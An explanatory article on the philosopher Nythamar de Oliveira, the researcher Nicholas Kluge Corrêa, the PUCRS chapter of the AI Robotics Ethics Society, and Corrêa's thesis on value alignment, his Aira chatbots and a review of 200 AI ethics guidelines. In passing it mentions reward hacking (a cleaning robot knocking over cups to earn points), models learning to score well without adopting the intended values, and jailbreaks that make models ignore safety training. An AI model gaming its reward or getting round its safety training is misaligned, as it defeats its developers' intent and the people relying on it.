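# Nythamar de Oliveira, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and the AI Robotics Ethics Society at PUCRS

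## Who are Nythamar de Oliveira and Nicholas Kluge Corrêa, and what is AIRES at PUCRS?

Nythamar de Oliveira is a philosopher at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio Grande do Sul (PUCRS), a private university in Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil. Nicholas Kluge Corrêa is a researcher in AI ethics and machine learning who took three degrees at PUCRS and now works at the University of Bonn in Germany. De Oliveira was Corrêa's PUCRS adviser for a joint doctorate on value alignment, which Corrêa finished in 2024. PUCRS and Bonn both supervised the work and both awarded the degree. They also worked together in the PUCRS chapter of the AI Robotics Ethics Society (AIRES), a non-profit that began in 2018 at the University of California, Los Angeles. Corrêa was the chapter's president from 2021 to 2024. De Oliveira sat on its advisory council and has coordinated the research network that funded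 some of its work.

Value alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act on human goals and values without harmful side effects. It is hard partly because a developer has to translate a goal into something a machine can measure and pursue, and the translation usually leaves something out. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point for every spill it mops up can earn more points by knocking over cups, which researchers call reward hacking. Some recent definitions of alignment are much wider. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, treats it as a repeated, two-way process between people and machines that has to support values that compete with one another, change with the setting and are hard to express. Alignment in this wider sense continues for as long as people use a system, whereas under the narrow definition a developer could in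 principle finish it before release.

### Nythamar de Oliveira

De Oliveira took his doctorate in philosophy at the State University of New York in 1994 and taught at the Federal University of Santa Catarina until 1999. PUCRS's undated staff profile, *Nythamar Hilario Fernandes de Oliveira Junior*, lists him as a full professor. He has been a researcher of CNPq, Brazil's federal research council, since 1995 and a visiting professor at the University of Toledo, Ohio, since 2007. His postdoctoral stays include the New School for Social Research in New York, the London School of Economics, Kassel, Miami and, in 2022, Université Paris 8. The Alexander von Humboldt Foundation, a German body that funds visiting scholars, made him a fellow in 2004–05 and again in 2012.

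Most of his career has had little to do with computers. His research at PUCRS is in ethics and political philosophy, on the state and theories of justice. He also belongs to a research group on neurophilosophy, which applies findings about the brain to philosophical questions, and he teaches in the graduate programmes in philosophy, communication and theology. From 2018 to 2022 he coordinated the philosophy area at CAPES, the federal agency that supports and grades graduate education in Brazil. The position had some influence in Brazilian philosophy, and he held it while the Porto Alegre chapter was getting started.

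De Oliveira seems to have come to AI through neighbouring areas of applied ethics. The colloquium series he chairs at PUCRS covers bioethics, neuroethics and AI ethics. He also co-wrote *Repensando a segurança da inteligência artificial com base na confiança* (Pasetti and de Oliveira, 2024), which discusses trust, AI security and protection against algorithmic discrimination, in which automated systems treat groups of people unequally. These topics are fairly close to his philosophical work on justice.

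### Nicholas Kluge Corrêa

Corrêa took a less usual route to philosophy. His undated *Curriculum vitae* lists a bachelor's degree in health sciences from PUCRS (2014), during which he assisted with studies of exercise in microgravity, and a master's in electrical engineering from the same university (2017). He then moved to the philosophy graduate programme for his doctorate. Public grants supported his graduate studies. He credits CNPq and DAAD, the German academic exchange service, and describes himself as a CAPES grant holder in *Ética e Segurança da Inteligência Artificial*, a guide from his doctoral years.

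Corrêa had been training machine learning models since his master's, and he continued to do so as a philosopher. In Corrêa, Galvão and Santos's *Meet the authors*, an October 2023 interview in the data-science journal *Patterns*, he described research as a form of "building things", whether papers or code repositories, and said that within AI research he was most interested in the question of what AI should do. Although he was writing a thesis on alignment, he was fairly relaxed about the technology. He called himself optimistic about its long-run effects and thought the climate crisis deserved far more attention than the newest chat model.

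By then he was living in Germany. He became a research scholar at Bonn in October 2023 and a postdoctoral researcher at the university's Center for Science and Thought in February 2024, where he still works. His University of Bonn staff page, *Nicholas Kluge Corrêa*, lists him in the philosophy part of "Certified AI", a project that develops ways to test AI systems against generally accepted standards. He also builds language models. In March 2026, the university's *Researchers develop a ChatGPT for Portuguese* (2026) identified him as the leader of the team behind a set of Portuguese models. That month, the related Polyglot project, which he started with the physicist Aniket Sen, held a workshop in Bonn for people who want to build language technology for their own communities.

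### AIRES and its chapter in Porto Alegre

AIRES started as a student club at UCLA. A year after its founding, it had more than 300 students and further chapters at the University of Southern California and Cornell, according to Mendez (2019), *Student group hosts Viennese delegation to discuss future of AI ethics*, a report for UCLA's student newspaper. Its president at the time was Aaron Hui, a fourth-year student of computational and systems biology. Hui complained that students gave little thought to the ethics of what they were building. He wanted developers to be trained in ethical values, and he wanted software that could explain its decisions in writing. Corrêa names Hui alone as the society's founder, but Mendez calls him one of several co-founders, and the UCLA chapter credits "Aaron Hui and his peers". The founding was therefore probably a group effort led by Hui.

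Two years later the society had more chapters. Corrêa (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics and Safety*, listed them at UCLA, Southern California, Caltech, Stanford, Cornell, Brown and PUCRS, and The AI Ethics Journal, the society's open-access journal, lists the same seven. PUCRS was the first chapter outside the United States, and a second Brazilian chapter had joined by October 2023. According to Brown University's *AIRES @ Brown*, the chapter there now shares an organisation with an AI safety group, and the university still classes it as an undergraduate club.

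The Porto Alegre chapter was a different sort of body from early on, with practising lawyers and professors working alongside students. In June 2022 it joined the university's graduate programmes in law and philosophy in writing to Brazil's Senate about three AI bills. The accompanying technical note, Sarlet, Corrêa and de Oliveira's *Contribuições escritas a respeito dos Projetos de Lei* (2022), describes the chapter as a research group in AI ethics and safety whose members come from several disciplines and generations. Corrêa calls it a "successful non-profit think tank" in his CV, though he is a former president of the chapter.

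The AIRES chapter at PUCRS was probably founded in early 2021, though no source gives an exact date. Corrêa dates his presidency from March 2021, and by that December he was describing the chapter in print as an established part of AIRES. For its first project, the chapter reviewed about 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines from around the world. Members read and sorted them by hand over nearly six months, mostly on video calls because of the pandemic.

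The chapter adopted the parent society's mission of teaching ethical principles to the people who will lead AI development, and added a regional focus. Camila Trindade Galvão, a lawyer and the chapter's vice-president in 2023, said in the *Patterns* interview that one aim was to bring the Global South into a debate that organisations in North America and Europe had dominated. She pointed out that most of the earlier studies came from the United States or the European Union, while Brazil has hunger, unemployment, racism and a digital divide on a different scale.

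Corrêa illustrates the group's concerns with a problem in systems already in use. Public defenders in Rio de Janeiro counted at least 58 mistaken image identifications between June 2019 and March 2020, which led to false accusations and in some cases to jail. Of the people wrongly accused, 70% were Black. In the same guide, Corrêa set aside reward hacking and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it), explaining that he was taking a short-term view. The chapter's practical work therefore began with problems fairly far from those usually grouped under value alignment, even though its president was writing a thesis on that subject.

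### Offices and founders

The technical note lists the chapter's officers. In June 2022, Corrêa was president and Diogo Massmann and Lara Sosa Marquez were vice-presidents. Below them were a marketing director, a finance director and two secretaries, one of whom was Galvão. De Oliveira had no executive office but is listed first on the advisory council, whose other members included Jair Tauchen, who later helped him run the colloquia. De Oliveira signed the letter to the Senate as coordinator of the philosophy graduate programme, and Corrêa signed for the chapter.

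Published statements about who founded the chapter do not quite match. In the interview, Corrêa and colleagues describe Corrêa as the chapter's president and founder. Under a photograph in the same article, they call de Oliveira "one of the founders of AIRES at PUCRS". Corrêa also writes in his CV that he founded the organisation, and mentions nobody else, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since he was one of the two people interviewed. Both descriptions could be true. A doctoral student may have had the idea and organised the group while a senior professor gave it standing inside the university, and people could fairly call either one a founder. That is a guess, and it would take a founding document or a statement from the parent society to settle the matter.

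### The two funded networks

The chapter gained more resources when it joined the Rede de Inteligência Artificial Ética e Segura (RAIES, the Network for Ethical and Safe AI), a research network of several organisations. De Oliveira coordinates the network, and FAPERGS, the research foundation of the state of Rio Grande do Sul, funds it. PUCRS also lists him as coordinator of the Responsible AI Platform (RAIP), a CNPq-funded group.

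According to Corrêa, RAIES grew out of the AIRES chapter at PUCRS. He writes in his *Curriculum vitae* that a grant of about 3 million reais (roughly 500,000 euros) to AIRES and PUCRS established the network, and that he wrote the proposal during his doctorate. He does not name the funder, but it was presumably FAPERGS. He was RAIES project lead from June 2022 to May 2024, working on tools for assessing the impact of algorithms and for building values into design, and mentoring students. De Oliveira was the network's coordinator, but that title does not show whose idea the network was. Corrêa's CV is weak evidence that he wrote the proposal until someone else confirms it.

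The clearest benefit to the chapter was research funding. Corrêa and colleagues name RAIES as the funder of the guideline review. The chapter also had its headquarters at Tecnopuc, the university's technology park, but it is unclear whether the network paid for the rooms or PUCRS provided them.

Partners are easiest to see in the colloquium of April 2024, which was the eighth in de Oliveira's series, the sixth AIRES Conference and a Humboldt Kolleg, a type of meeting that the Humboldt Foundation sponsors. Its supporters included FAPERGS, CNPq, CAPES, DAAD, the Brazilian bioethics society and NAVI, a partner at Tecnopuc, according to *VIII Colóquio Internacional de Bioética, Neuroética e Ética da IA* (2024), the announcement by ANPOF, Brazil's association of philosophy graduate programmes. The advertised speakers included the Oxford ethicists Julian Savulescu and Roger Crisp and the president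 of AIRES at UCLA. All six organisers belonged to RAIES, and some came from the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul, across town.

RAIP's contribution is much harder to determine. Its coordinator and funder are known, but neither Corrêa's CV nor the *Patterns* interview mentions RAIP, and there is no good reason to credit it with the chapter's money or premises.

### Are they still active?

Corrêa's presidency ended in April 2024, the month of that colloquium, and he was not among its organisers. His work for RAIES ended a month later. He writes in his CV that the chapter "remains actively engaged in research and policy-making to this day", but he names no successor or recent project. The CV includes an award from 2025, so this version dates from that year or later.

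De Oliveira has remained active. He and Tauchen edited *Artificial Intelligence and Sustainability*, a volume from the ninth colloquium, which met at PUCRS in April 2025. It collects twelve pieces by the colloquium's speakers and one by the American philosopher Christine Cuomo, who also gave the keynote at another PUCRS colloquium in November 2025. The publisher's description of the book does not mention AIRES, RAIES or RAIP. The network may still organize the colloquia without using its name, or they may have continued after it ended. An undated PUCRS profile says that de Oliveira "currently" coordinates both RAIES and RAIP. The last dated event that clearly carried the AIRES and RAIES names was the April 2024 meeting, and it is unclear whether the chapter or either network was still operating in 2026.

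## What did the supervised doctorate contribute to value alignment?

Corrêa's thesis, *Dynamic Normativity* (2024), offers a framework that connects moral philosophy to the training of language models. It also usefully discusses how developers should combine people's conflicting preferences, and it comes with a series of small, open chatbots called Aira. Corrêa's much more ambitious central claim is that any attempt to align a learning system will fail unless it meets his conditions. He does not establish that claim, and the chatbots do not test it.

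The PUCRS library entry for the thesis, Corrêa (2024), lists de Oliveira as adviser, Michael Schulz of Bonn as co-adviser and CAPES as the funder. Bonn's entry, Kluge Corrêa (2024), *Dynamic Normativity*, lists both men as referees and gives 13 May 2024 as the date of acceptance. Corrêa also names FAPERGS among the project's funders in the code repository for the chatbots, Corrêa (2023), *Aira*.

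It is hard to tell how much de Oliveira shaped the content of the thesis. It has no acknowledgements section, and the preface thanks nobody. Corrêa writes "we" throughout, but he is the only author. The best evidence of a shared idea is a paper the two men published before the thesis began.

### The 2020 paper on dynamic cognition

*Modelos dinâmicos aplicados à aprendizagem de valores em inteligência artificial* (Corrêa and De Oliveira, 2020) starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. If the thesis is right, a machine will not pick up human morals just by becoming more intelligent, and developers have to give it values some other way. Corrêa and De Oliveira suspect that this is difficult because researchers try to represent values inside the machine, either as explicit symbols or as patterns in a neural network.

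The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that much human know-how fits neither format, because it comes from being practically engaged in a situation. Corrêa and De Oliveira follow him and suggest, only as a possible approach, "situated embodied dynamics", which models an agent's brain, body and surroundings as one changing system. The paper came out in July 2020 in *Veritas*, the PUCRS philosophy journal, and Corrêa dates the start of the thesis to early 2021.

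Part of this idea survives in the thesis, much more in its philosophy than in its engineering. Corrêa still holds that intelligence arises from the interaction between an agent and its environment, and he extends this to moral norms. However, he now treats Dreyfus mostly as an opponent, and lists Dreyfus's arguments against machine intelligence among the objections to his own view. The Aira chatbots are ordinary neural networks, the kind of system that the 2020 paper found inadequate for learning values.

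### Why alignment is both technical and philosophical

The technical half of the problem comes from how developers train neural networks. They write a loss function, which measures the network's error, and repeatedly adjust the network in whatever direction reduces that error. This reliably finds the best answer when fitting a straight line to data, but a neural network's error surface has many low points, and two networks with equally low error can behave quite differently. Corrêa gives the example of a network trained to tell dogs from cats using only pictures of white dogs and black cats. It may have learned to detect brightness instead, and the developer will find out only after training.

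Following earlier research, Corrêa divides the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment concerns the gap between what people want and the objective they write down, while inner alignment concerns the gap between that objective and what the finished model actually pursues. He works on outer alignment and mostly leaves inner alignment aside, which matters a lot for his central claim.

Alignment needs philosophy because somebody has to decide what the objective should express. An aligned system could do exactly what the user typed, what the user meant, or what people would endorse after careful reflection. These goals call for different training data. A developer who favours virtue ethics might collect examples of admirable conduct, whereas a consequentialist would try to model the value of outcomes. Corrêa agrees with the political philosopher John Rawls that even a correct moral theory would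 probably fail to convince everyone, so he looks for a process that can accommodate disagreement rather than for the one true theory.

He also blames universities for keeping engineering and philosophy apart. He says engineers dismiss philosophers for not understanding neural networks, philosophers dismiss engineers for not understanding ethics, and departments rarely admit students from the other field. Corrêa had some personal experience of moving between the two fields, since he had a master's in engineering.

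### The necessary conditions

Four of the conditions are background assumptions, mostly about people:

1. Goals are a fundamental part of intelligent and intentional behaviour.
2. Intentions run through human behaviour.
3. Preferences about what ought to happen run through human intentions.
4. By acting, people leave traces of their preferences in their environment.

Corrêa illustrates the second with someone carrying boxes from one place to another. After a trip and a half, an onlooker can guess what the person is trying to do. He illustrates the third with someone who plans a week on the beach. That person intends to relax, perhaps because they believe people should take care of themselves. The fourth extends the idea to people's surroundings, which they have already arranged to suit what they value. He concludes that a system with an accurate model of human intentions and the human environment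 could learn about values indirectly.

Corrêa says these four conditions concern the "permissibility" of alignment. He seems to mean that they make alignment possible, since he explains that a learning-based approach needs them to work and that they guarantee nothing by themselves. They do not address whether it is morally acceptable to build such a system.

The doctorate's contributions depend on fairly contentious philosophy. Corrêa adopts physicalism, the view that everything that exists is ultimately physical, and functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays. Together, these views allow a machine to have goals and to recognise them in others. People who think that only living or conscious beings can have intentions will deny that a machine can have goals.

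The economist Amartya Sen raised the more practical difficulty that people's actions are an unreliable guide to their preferences, since people sometimes act against what they prefer because of commitment, law or custom. Corrêa partly accepts this, noting that people care about things no observer could infer from their surroundings, such as the victims of a distant civil war. He proposes asking people what they value as well as watching them. This is sensible, but it weakens the case that the fourth condition is necessary. If asking works well enough, a system might learn values without inferring them from the environment.

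### The sufficient conditions

The other three conditions are requirements for building the system. Developers have to combine human preferences coherently, include those preferences in what the system learns from, and add safeguards that limit harm. The learning requirement is the most familiar, and Aira mainly implements that one.

#### Combining preferences

The chapter on combining preferences is probably the most useful part of the thesis. AI developers often ask people to compare a model's answers and then turn the votes into a ranking. Corrêa complains that developers almost never justify the voting rule they use, even though different rules can produce different winners.

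One rule he examines is ranked pairs, which the open-source chatbot project Open Assistant used. It compares every option with every other, accepts the widest victories first, and discards any result that would create a circle. Corrêa shows that this rule can behave oddly when new people join, using an example he adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. Twenty-four people rank four options, and then eight more arrive:

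| People | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 8 | A, B, C, D |
| 3 | D, A, B, C |
| 6 | D, A, C, B |
| 7 | B, C, D, A |
| 8 newcomers | C and D tied, then B, then A |

D wins among the first 24 people. All eight newcomers prefer D to B, yet adding them makes B the winner. This violates voting theory's participation criterion, and it would be awkward for a developer who keeps updating a model with new feedback.

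Corrêa's alternative is the Borda count. For each ranking, an option scores the number of options below it minus the number above it, and the rule averages those scores over all the voters:

$$\text{Score}(A) = \sum_i w_i \, (\text{options below } A - \text{options above } A)$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of people who hold ranking $i$. Corrêa calculates that D wins the enlarged vote with 0.75 and concludes that the Borda count keeps D in first place.

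The example does not quite show this, because Corrêa accidentally swaps the weights of the group of eight and the group of six between the two votes. With the original weights, A would have won the first Borda vote with 0.5, while D would have scored about −0.17. D wins the enlarged vote with 0.375, so the newcomers change the winner from A to D, as they wanted. The general point still holds, because the Borda count satisfies the participation criterion and ranked pairs does not.

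The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements all at once. The Borda count can pass over an option that most people rank first, and voters can manipulate it by lying about their preferences. Corrêa suggests that developers might use both a majority method, to build the first version of a model, and the Borda count, for updates.

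#### Limiting harm

Even a fair vote can produce a preference for harming a minority, and Corrêa thinks a system should not act on such a preference. He also worries about Goodhart's law, by which a measure tends to stop tracking its intended target once somebody optimises it. The system therefore needs limits that do not come from its users' votes.

He looks for these limits in laws, customs and shared agreements, which he calls environmental values and compares to a social contract. As an example, he uses principles from the AIRES chapter's review of AI ethics guidelines, such as the principle that AI systems should not harm people. By the same reasoning, a robot that has to cross a room full of expensive vases should take the route that breaks the fewest.

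### Does the argument support the central claim?

The first problem is Corrêa's labels. In logic, a sufficient condition guarantees a result, but the result can also occur without it. A perfect score is sufficient to pass an exam, but students can pass without one. The central claim holds only if each of the three "sufficient" conditions is also necessary. Corrêa seems to use "sufficient" for practical requirements added to the background assumptions. A charitable reader can ignore the labels and take him to mean that all seven conditions must hold.

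In the preface, Corrêa promises that the fourth chapter will defend "the necessity and soundness of the conditions", but he mostly does not try to do so. He opens the chapter by warning that he will not defend any foundational position, only lay out and justify the assumptions he is willing to accept. Those assumptions may be a productive starting point for an engineer, but they do not rule out other routes to alignment. One that Corrêa mentions is to find the parts of a neural network responsible for unwanted behaviour and remove them, which he thinks would probably be more robust than current training methods. He also argues for guardrails on the grounds that developers cannot yet build systems they understand, so the argument would be weaker if they learned how.

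The three requirements are probably not sufficient in the ordinary sense either. A developer could combine preferences well, write them into the objective and add guardrails, and the trained model might still pursue something else. Corrêa set aside this problem, known as inner alignment, but he acknowledges the risk. He thinks his own models learned to produce text that scores well and did not learn to care about politeness. He also takes jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, as evidence that unwanted behaviour remains in the model after that training.

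Elsewhere in the thesis, Corrêa makes a weaker claim that is much easier to accept. He writes that a system is aligned to the degree that it meets the three requirements, though he does not say at what point a partly aligned system counts as a failure. On this reading, Dynamic Normativity is a checklist of good questions for developers about whose preferences they are using, how they combined them and what stops the system when those preferences are harmful. By his account, many developers had skipped the second question.

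### The Aira chatbots

Aira is a set of assistant models for academic research only, which Corrêa made by retraining existing language models, including GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and TinyLlama. The models have between 124 million and 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), which was small even in 2024, and come in English and Brazilian Portuguese versions. Corrêa released the code, data and models openly so that other researchers could repeat the work cheaply.

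The training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Corrêa took prompts from public datasets and collected the answers from chatbots that other developers had aligned, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The first version of the dataset had about 41,000 pairs of prompts and answers, the second about 81,000 short conversations, and the third 50,000 longer ones. Some examples show an assistant refusing a request.

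For the second stage, Corrêa assembled 35,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one and limits how far the model moves from a frozen copy of the original. He had the resources to do this only for the smallest model.

He tested the English models on school science questions (ARC), toxic language about minority groups (ToxiGen) and common falsehoods (TruthfulQA). Higher scores are better on all three:

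| Model | ARC | ToxiGen | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 21.84 | 43.62 | 40.67 |
| Aira version, after imitation | 24.57 | 48.62 | 41.02 |
| Aira version, after DPO | 24.66 | 54.79 | 42.61 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion parameters | 30.89 | 42.13 | 39.55 |
| Aira version, after imitation | 25.26 | 51.59 | 50.81 |

The average score and the ToxiGen score rose for all eight English models after the imitation stage. Corrêa writes that truthfulness improved for every model, but in his figures the score fell from 40.76 to 38.53 for the 355-million-parameter model. All three models with more than a billion parameters got worse at ARC, a test of science questions. Corrêa reads this as a possible "capability tax", in which a model loses some general ability as it becomes a better assistant. I would put little weight on the small ARC gains, since most of the questions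 have four options and guessing would score about 25.

The Portuguese results were stranger, because the largest model did significantly worse than the smallest on a public leaderboard. ToxiGen had no Portuguese version. Corrêa reasonably asks what these tests measure if they do not carry over across languages.

Corrêa also trained a separate reward model, which scores answers by how much a person would probably like them. It picked the answer people preferred in 55% of a set of human comparisons, against 59% for Open Assistant's model and 50% for chance. In his public demo, the program writes several answers, removes those that a toxicity filter flags, and shows the user the highest-scoring answer left, or a stock message if none passes.

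Aira puts the learning and harm-reduction requirements into practice, but the models provide little evidence about the framework as a whole. Corrêa recruited no human raters and instead used Open Assistant's reward model to rank the answers he generated himself, so he never had conflicting preferences to combine. He calls the work a proof of concept, which seems right because other researchers had developed the training methods and he did not compare a model that met all his conditions with one that broke them.

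### De Oliveira's critical theory of AI

De Oliveira took a different direction in his own 2024 article, *Revisitando o equilíbrio reflexivo amplo numa teoria crítica da IA*. It returns to wide reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their particular moral judgments, general principles and background theories until they fit together. He brings this method into a critical theory of AI that draws on ecofeminism, which links the domination of women to that of nature, and on decolonial thought, which examines the hierarchies that colonialism left behind. Later in 2024 he co-taught a PUCRS course on "critical approaches" to AI ethics, according to its syllabus, *Introduction to Neurophilosophy VIII* (de Oliveira and Barbosa, 2024).

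Both men distrust principlism. Corrêa complains that vague principles hide real disagreements and help companies argue for self-regulation, and de Oliveira wants to avoid the "normativism" of principle-based models. Both also look for coherence among conflicting moral views, though Corrêa uses voting rules to do so.

De Oliveira wants to avoid the reductionism of physicalist theories, while Corrêa makes physicalism a foundation of his thesis. This disagreement may be narrower than it sounds, because Corrêa denies that physics or computation is always the right language for explaining complex things such as intelligence. They probably differ more over where to start. Corrêa begins with the preferences people already have and treats inequality mainly as background and as a reason for guardrails. A decolonial critic would ask how those preferences formed and who had the power to shape them.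 Corrêa does not name de Oliveira in the chapter on his framework's philosophical foundations, so he does not address this disagreement with his adviser in the thesis.

### Views on AI risk, and later work

De Oliveira's clearest statement on AI risk is his 2020 paper with Corrêa, in which they warn that careless AI development could end badly for humanity and call it extremely important to align AI with human values. Corrêa has stayed with the subject, although in the 2023 *Patterns* interview he was optimistic about AI and more worried about the climate.

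The thesis helps explain how Corrêa can hold both views. He thinks that artificial general intelligence, a system able to handle a very wide range of tasks, is a real possibility and worth preparing for. He doubts that it would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors, because he expects each improvement to take more resources than the last. He considers chatbots that insult people or make things up already misaligned, so his case for alignment does not depend on a future catastrophe. He also thinks alignment researchers lost support by starting with the more speculative dangers.

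Corrêa's later work deals with more powerful systems. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (Mai, Kaczér et al., 2025), a workshop paper with Corrêa as third of four authors, examines how people could supervise an AI that reasons better than they do while human values keep changing. It proposes training the AI to break a hard task into smaller ones that people can still judge. The paper takes up a problem Corrêa had left open in his thesis, where he noted that human oversight does not scale.

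The proposal depends on what Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalization, the hypothesis that if the solutions to the small tasks are aligned, the complete solution will be too. This could easily fail, because someone could approve every step of a plan and still object to the result, for instance if each step reveals a harmless piece of information and the pieces together identify a private person. Their paper is a roadmap, and they call for researchers to measure how well the hypothesis holds.

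## What research and Portuguese-language resources came of the group?

The group's first project, an open database of 200 AI ethics guidelines, is probably its most reusable. Its members then argued in several papers that guidelines change little by themselves, and they produced a free guide and an assessment procedure to help developers act on them. The procedure looks sensible, but they had not tested it on a real product before publishing it. Corrêa also led work on a series of language models for Portuguese. De Oliveira is an author of the guideline review, the papers on principles, the assessment procedure and the first pair of models, but not of the developer guide or the larger Tucano models that followed.

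### The review of 200 guidelines

In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) surveyed 200 AI ethics guidelines from 37 countries to find out whether governments, companies and other organisations agree on the principles that should govern AI. For years the largest such survey had been one by Anna Jobin and colleagues, which covered 84 documents, none of them from Latin America. Corrêa is the first of the article's eleven authors and de Oliveira is the last.

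The team started with two public inventories of 167 and 90 documents. They removed duplicates, searched the web for more documents, and kept only texts they could read in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish. In the first phase, each member read a share of the documents by hand and recorded who had published each one, where and when, and how it described each principle. In the second phase, one member reviewed the whole sample to apply the same standards throughout, and took uncertain cases back to the team. They grouped similar principles into one category. A principle kept its own category only if it came up more than ten times and did not fit anywhere else.

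This left 17 principles: accountability, beneficence, children's rights, dignity, diversity, freedom, education, human-centredness, intellectual property, fairness, labour rights, cooperation, privacy, reliability, sustainability, transparency and truthfulness. The five most common were transparency, reliability, fairness, privacy and accountability. Reliability appeared in 78% of the documents. The team collected 137 descriptions of privacy, which would put it in about 68% of the documents if each description came from a different one. Governments most often asked for transparency (89.5%), companies for reliability (87.5%) and civil-society groups for fairness (88.2%).

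The documents use the same words but often define them differently. One policy paper defines fairness as AI providing social and economic opportunities for everyone, while a set of principles from New Zealand requires only that AI systems do not unjustly harm people. Most documents hold developers accountable for their systems, but some extend accountability to users and even to algorithms.

The sample comes mostly from rich countries:

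| Origin | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 69 | 34.5% |
| Western Europe | 63 | 31.5% |
| East Asia | 23 | 11.5% |
| Intergovernmental bodies | 13 | 6.5% |
| Latin America (3 from Brazil) | 7 | 3.5% |
| Africa | 1 | 0.5% |

North America and Western Europe together make up two thirds of the sample. Corrêa and colleagues write "a third", but this seems to be a slip, since their counts for the two regions add up to 132 documents.

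They also sorted the documents by time horizon. About 47% dealt mainly with current problems such as discrimination and privacy, 52% combined current and longer-term concerns, and 2% (1.5% elsewhere in the article) looked mainly at the long term. They call the low attention to long-term impacts "alarming", which seems overstated because half of the documents raised longer-term concerns. But the combined category includes job losses and environmental damage as well as existential risk, so the figures do not show how many organisations worry about losing control of advanced AI.

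The finding that mattered most for the group's later work was how few of the documents proposed binding rules. Only 4.5% did, while about 98% offered guidance with no legal force (a document could do both). Even among government documents, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Only 2% of the sample contained practical tools for developers.

#### How far to trust the figures

Corrêa and colleagues wanted to include more voices from outside Europe and North America, but admit they mostly failed. Only 11 of the documents they reviewed came from China, compared with 58 from the United States, although China published more AI papers in 2019. Only one came from Africa, although 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had data-protection laws. They attribute these gaps to their limited languages, the lack of representative databases and their focus on guidelines, which excludes laws and academic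 debate. They had criticised earlier reviews for selecting documents by popularity, but they started from two existing inventories, which probably introduced some of the same bias. The review therefore gives a decent overview of published guidelines in five languages, but is a poor measure of how much each region cares about AI ethics.

Relying on one final reviewer makes the coding more consistent, but it also spreads that person's errors through the whole dataset. The risk is real because much of the coding took interpretation. Corrêa and colleagues explained in their *Patterns* interview that a document might contain a promise to look after personal data but not the word "privacy". They reply that they defined observable features for each category, settled doubtful cases together and released all their data and code. The release lets other people find mistakes, but the article reports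 no measure of how often two readers agreed. Having a second person recode a few dozen documents would have provided one with little extra work.

The gender figures are weaker still. Two thirds of the documents named no authors. For the rest, Corrêa and colleagues used software to guess each person's likely nationality and then their gender from the first name, and counted 549 men and 281 women. They accept that this method makes biased errors and cannot identify non-binary people, but they point to outside statistics that show a similar imbalance. The gap is so large that men probably outnumber women among the named authors, but the figures do not show whether the same is true of the unsigned documents.

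In 2023 Corrêa planned a larger second version of the dataset and a similar review of the risks of AI models. The team later released the review.

### Why principles alone change little

Corrêa and de Oliveira argued against relying on guidelines before the review was published. In *Good AI for the Present of Humanity* (2021), an article in the parent society's journal, they write that ethics should not serve as "a soft version of the law". Their best evidence is a 2018 experiment by Andrew McNamara and colleagues, who gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers moral dilemmas from software work. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had no detectable effect on the participants' decisions.

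Corrêa and de Oliveira also criticise AI guidelines for what they omit. Of the 22 prominent guidelines in one earlier review, only nine mentioned labour rights or technological unemployment, and two mentioned the lack of diversity in the AI industry. They think this is because a few highly industrialised countries write most of the guidelines, while problems such as mass unemployment affect developing ones more. They ask who is looking after people now, though they do not dismiss research on aligning future AI systems.

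They propose an international treaty that would require public approval of AI technologies before deployment and let an international court prosecute companies for AI-related crimes against humanity. They raise some good objections themselves. Majorities sometimes vote for inhumane policies, and few people have the time or attention to judge hundreds of technologies. They suggest that AI might help citizens take part in that many decisions, but the public would then have to check that AI too.

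*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) compares AI ethics with bioethics, where debates about matters such as cloning eventually led to laws. Following the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, it identifies three things that medicine has and software development lacks: a common goal (the patient's health), a long ethical tradition, and legal accountability. Doctors can lose their licence for misconduct, but programmers in many countries, including Brazil, do not need one. The paper concludes that governments should regulate the industry and, perhaps as a first step, the profession.

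They support this with interviews that other researchers conducted at three Finnish healthcare start-ups. The developers there recognised transparency as an aim but did not formally pursue it, and one described their responsibility as keeping the project on schedule. Three companies and one experiment are fairly thin evidence about a whole industry. The experiment also tested whether a code sways individual developers, but guidelines could still matter by shaping later laws, as the comparison with bioethics suggests. They accept principles as a starting point, and their narrower claim, that unenforced principles do not reliably change what developers do, is quite plausible.

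The 2022 paper's reference list gives ten authors for the preprint of the guideline review, and de Oliveira is not among them. He was probably added as an author between the preprint and the journal article.

### The guide for developers

Corrêa's free guide was an early attempt to put principles into practice. He wrote it alone and published it in Portuguese and English as a work in progress. It follows a machine learning model through six stages: collecting data, developing the model, evaluating it, turning its output into a decision, deploying it and monitoring it. His running example is a model that predicts type 2 diabetes.

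Corrêa then describes seven ways bias can enter, using a scheme by the computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag. A diabetes model that relies heavily on body mass index may wrongly flag bodybuilders, which is a measurement problem. A face-recognition system can do well on a test set with few brown-skinned people and then fail in Brazil, which is an evaluation problem. Deployment can also cause harm when people use a model for something its developers never intended, such as using a tool for predicting reoffending to set the length of a prison sentence.

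The guide's main Brazilian case is police use of facial recognition. In 2019, 90.5% of the people arrested with the help of facial recognition and video monitoring were Black, and Bahia accounted for just over half of the arrests. Corrêa warns against blaming this simply on "biased data", since people make choices at every stage. The percentage does not show how much is due to software errors and how much to other causes, such as where police put the cameras and whose faces are on the watch list. He also cites the wrongful accusations in Rio de Janeiro, which are better evidence of mistaken identification.

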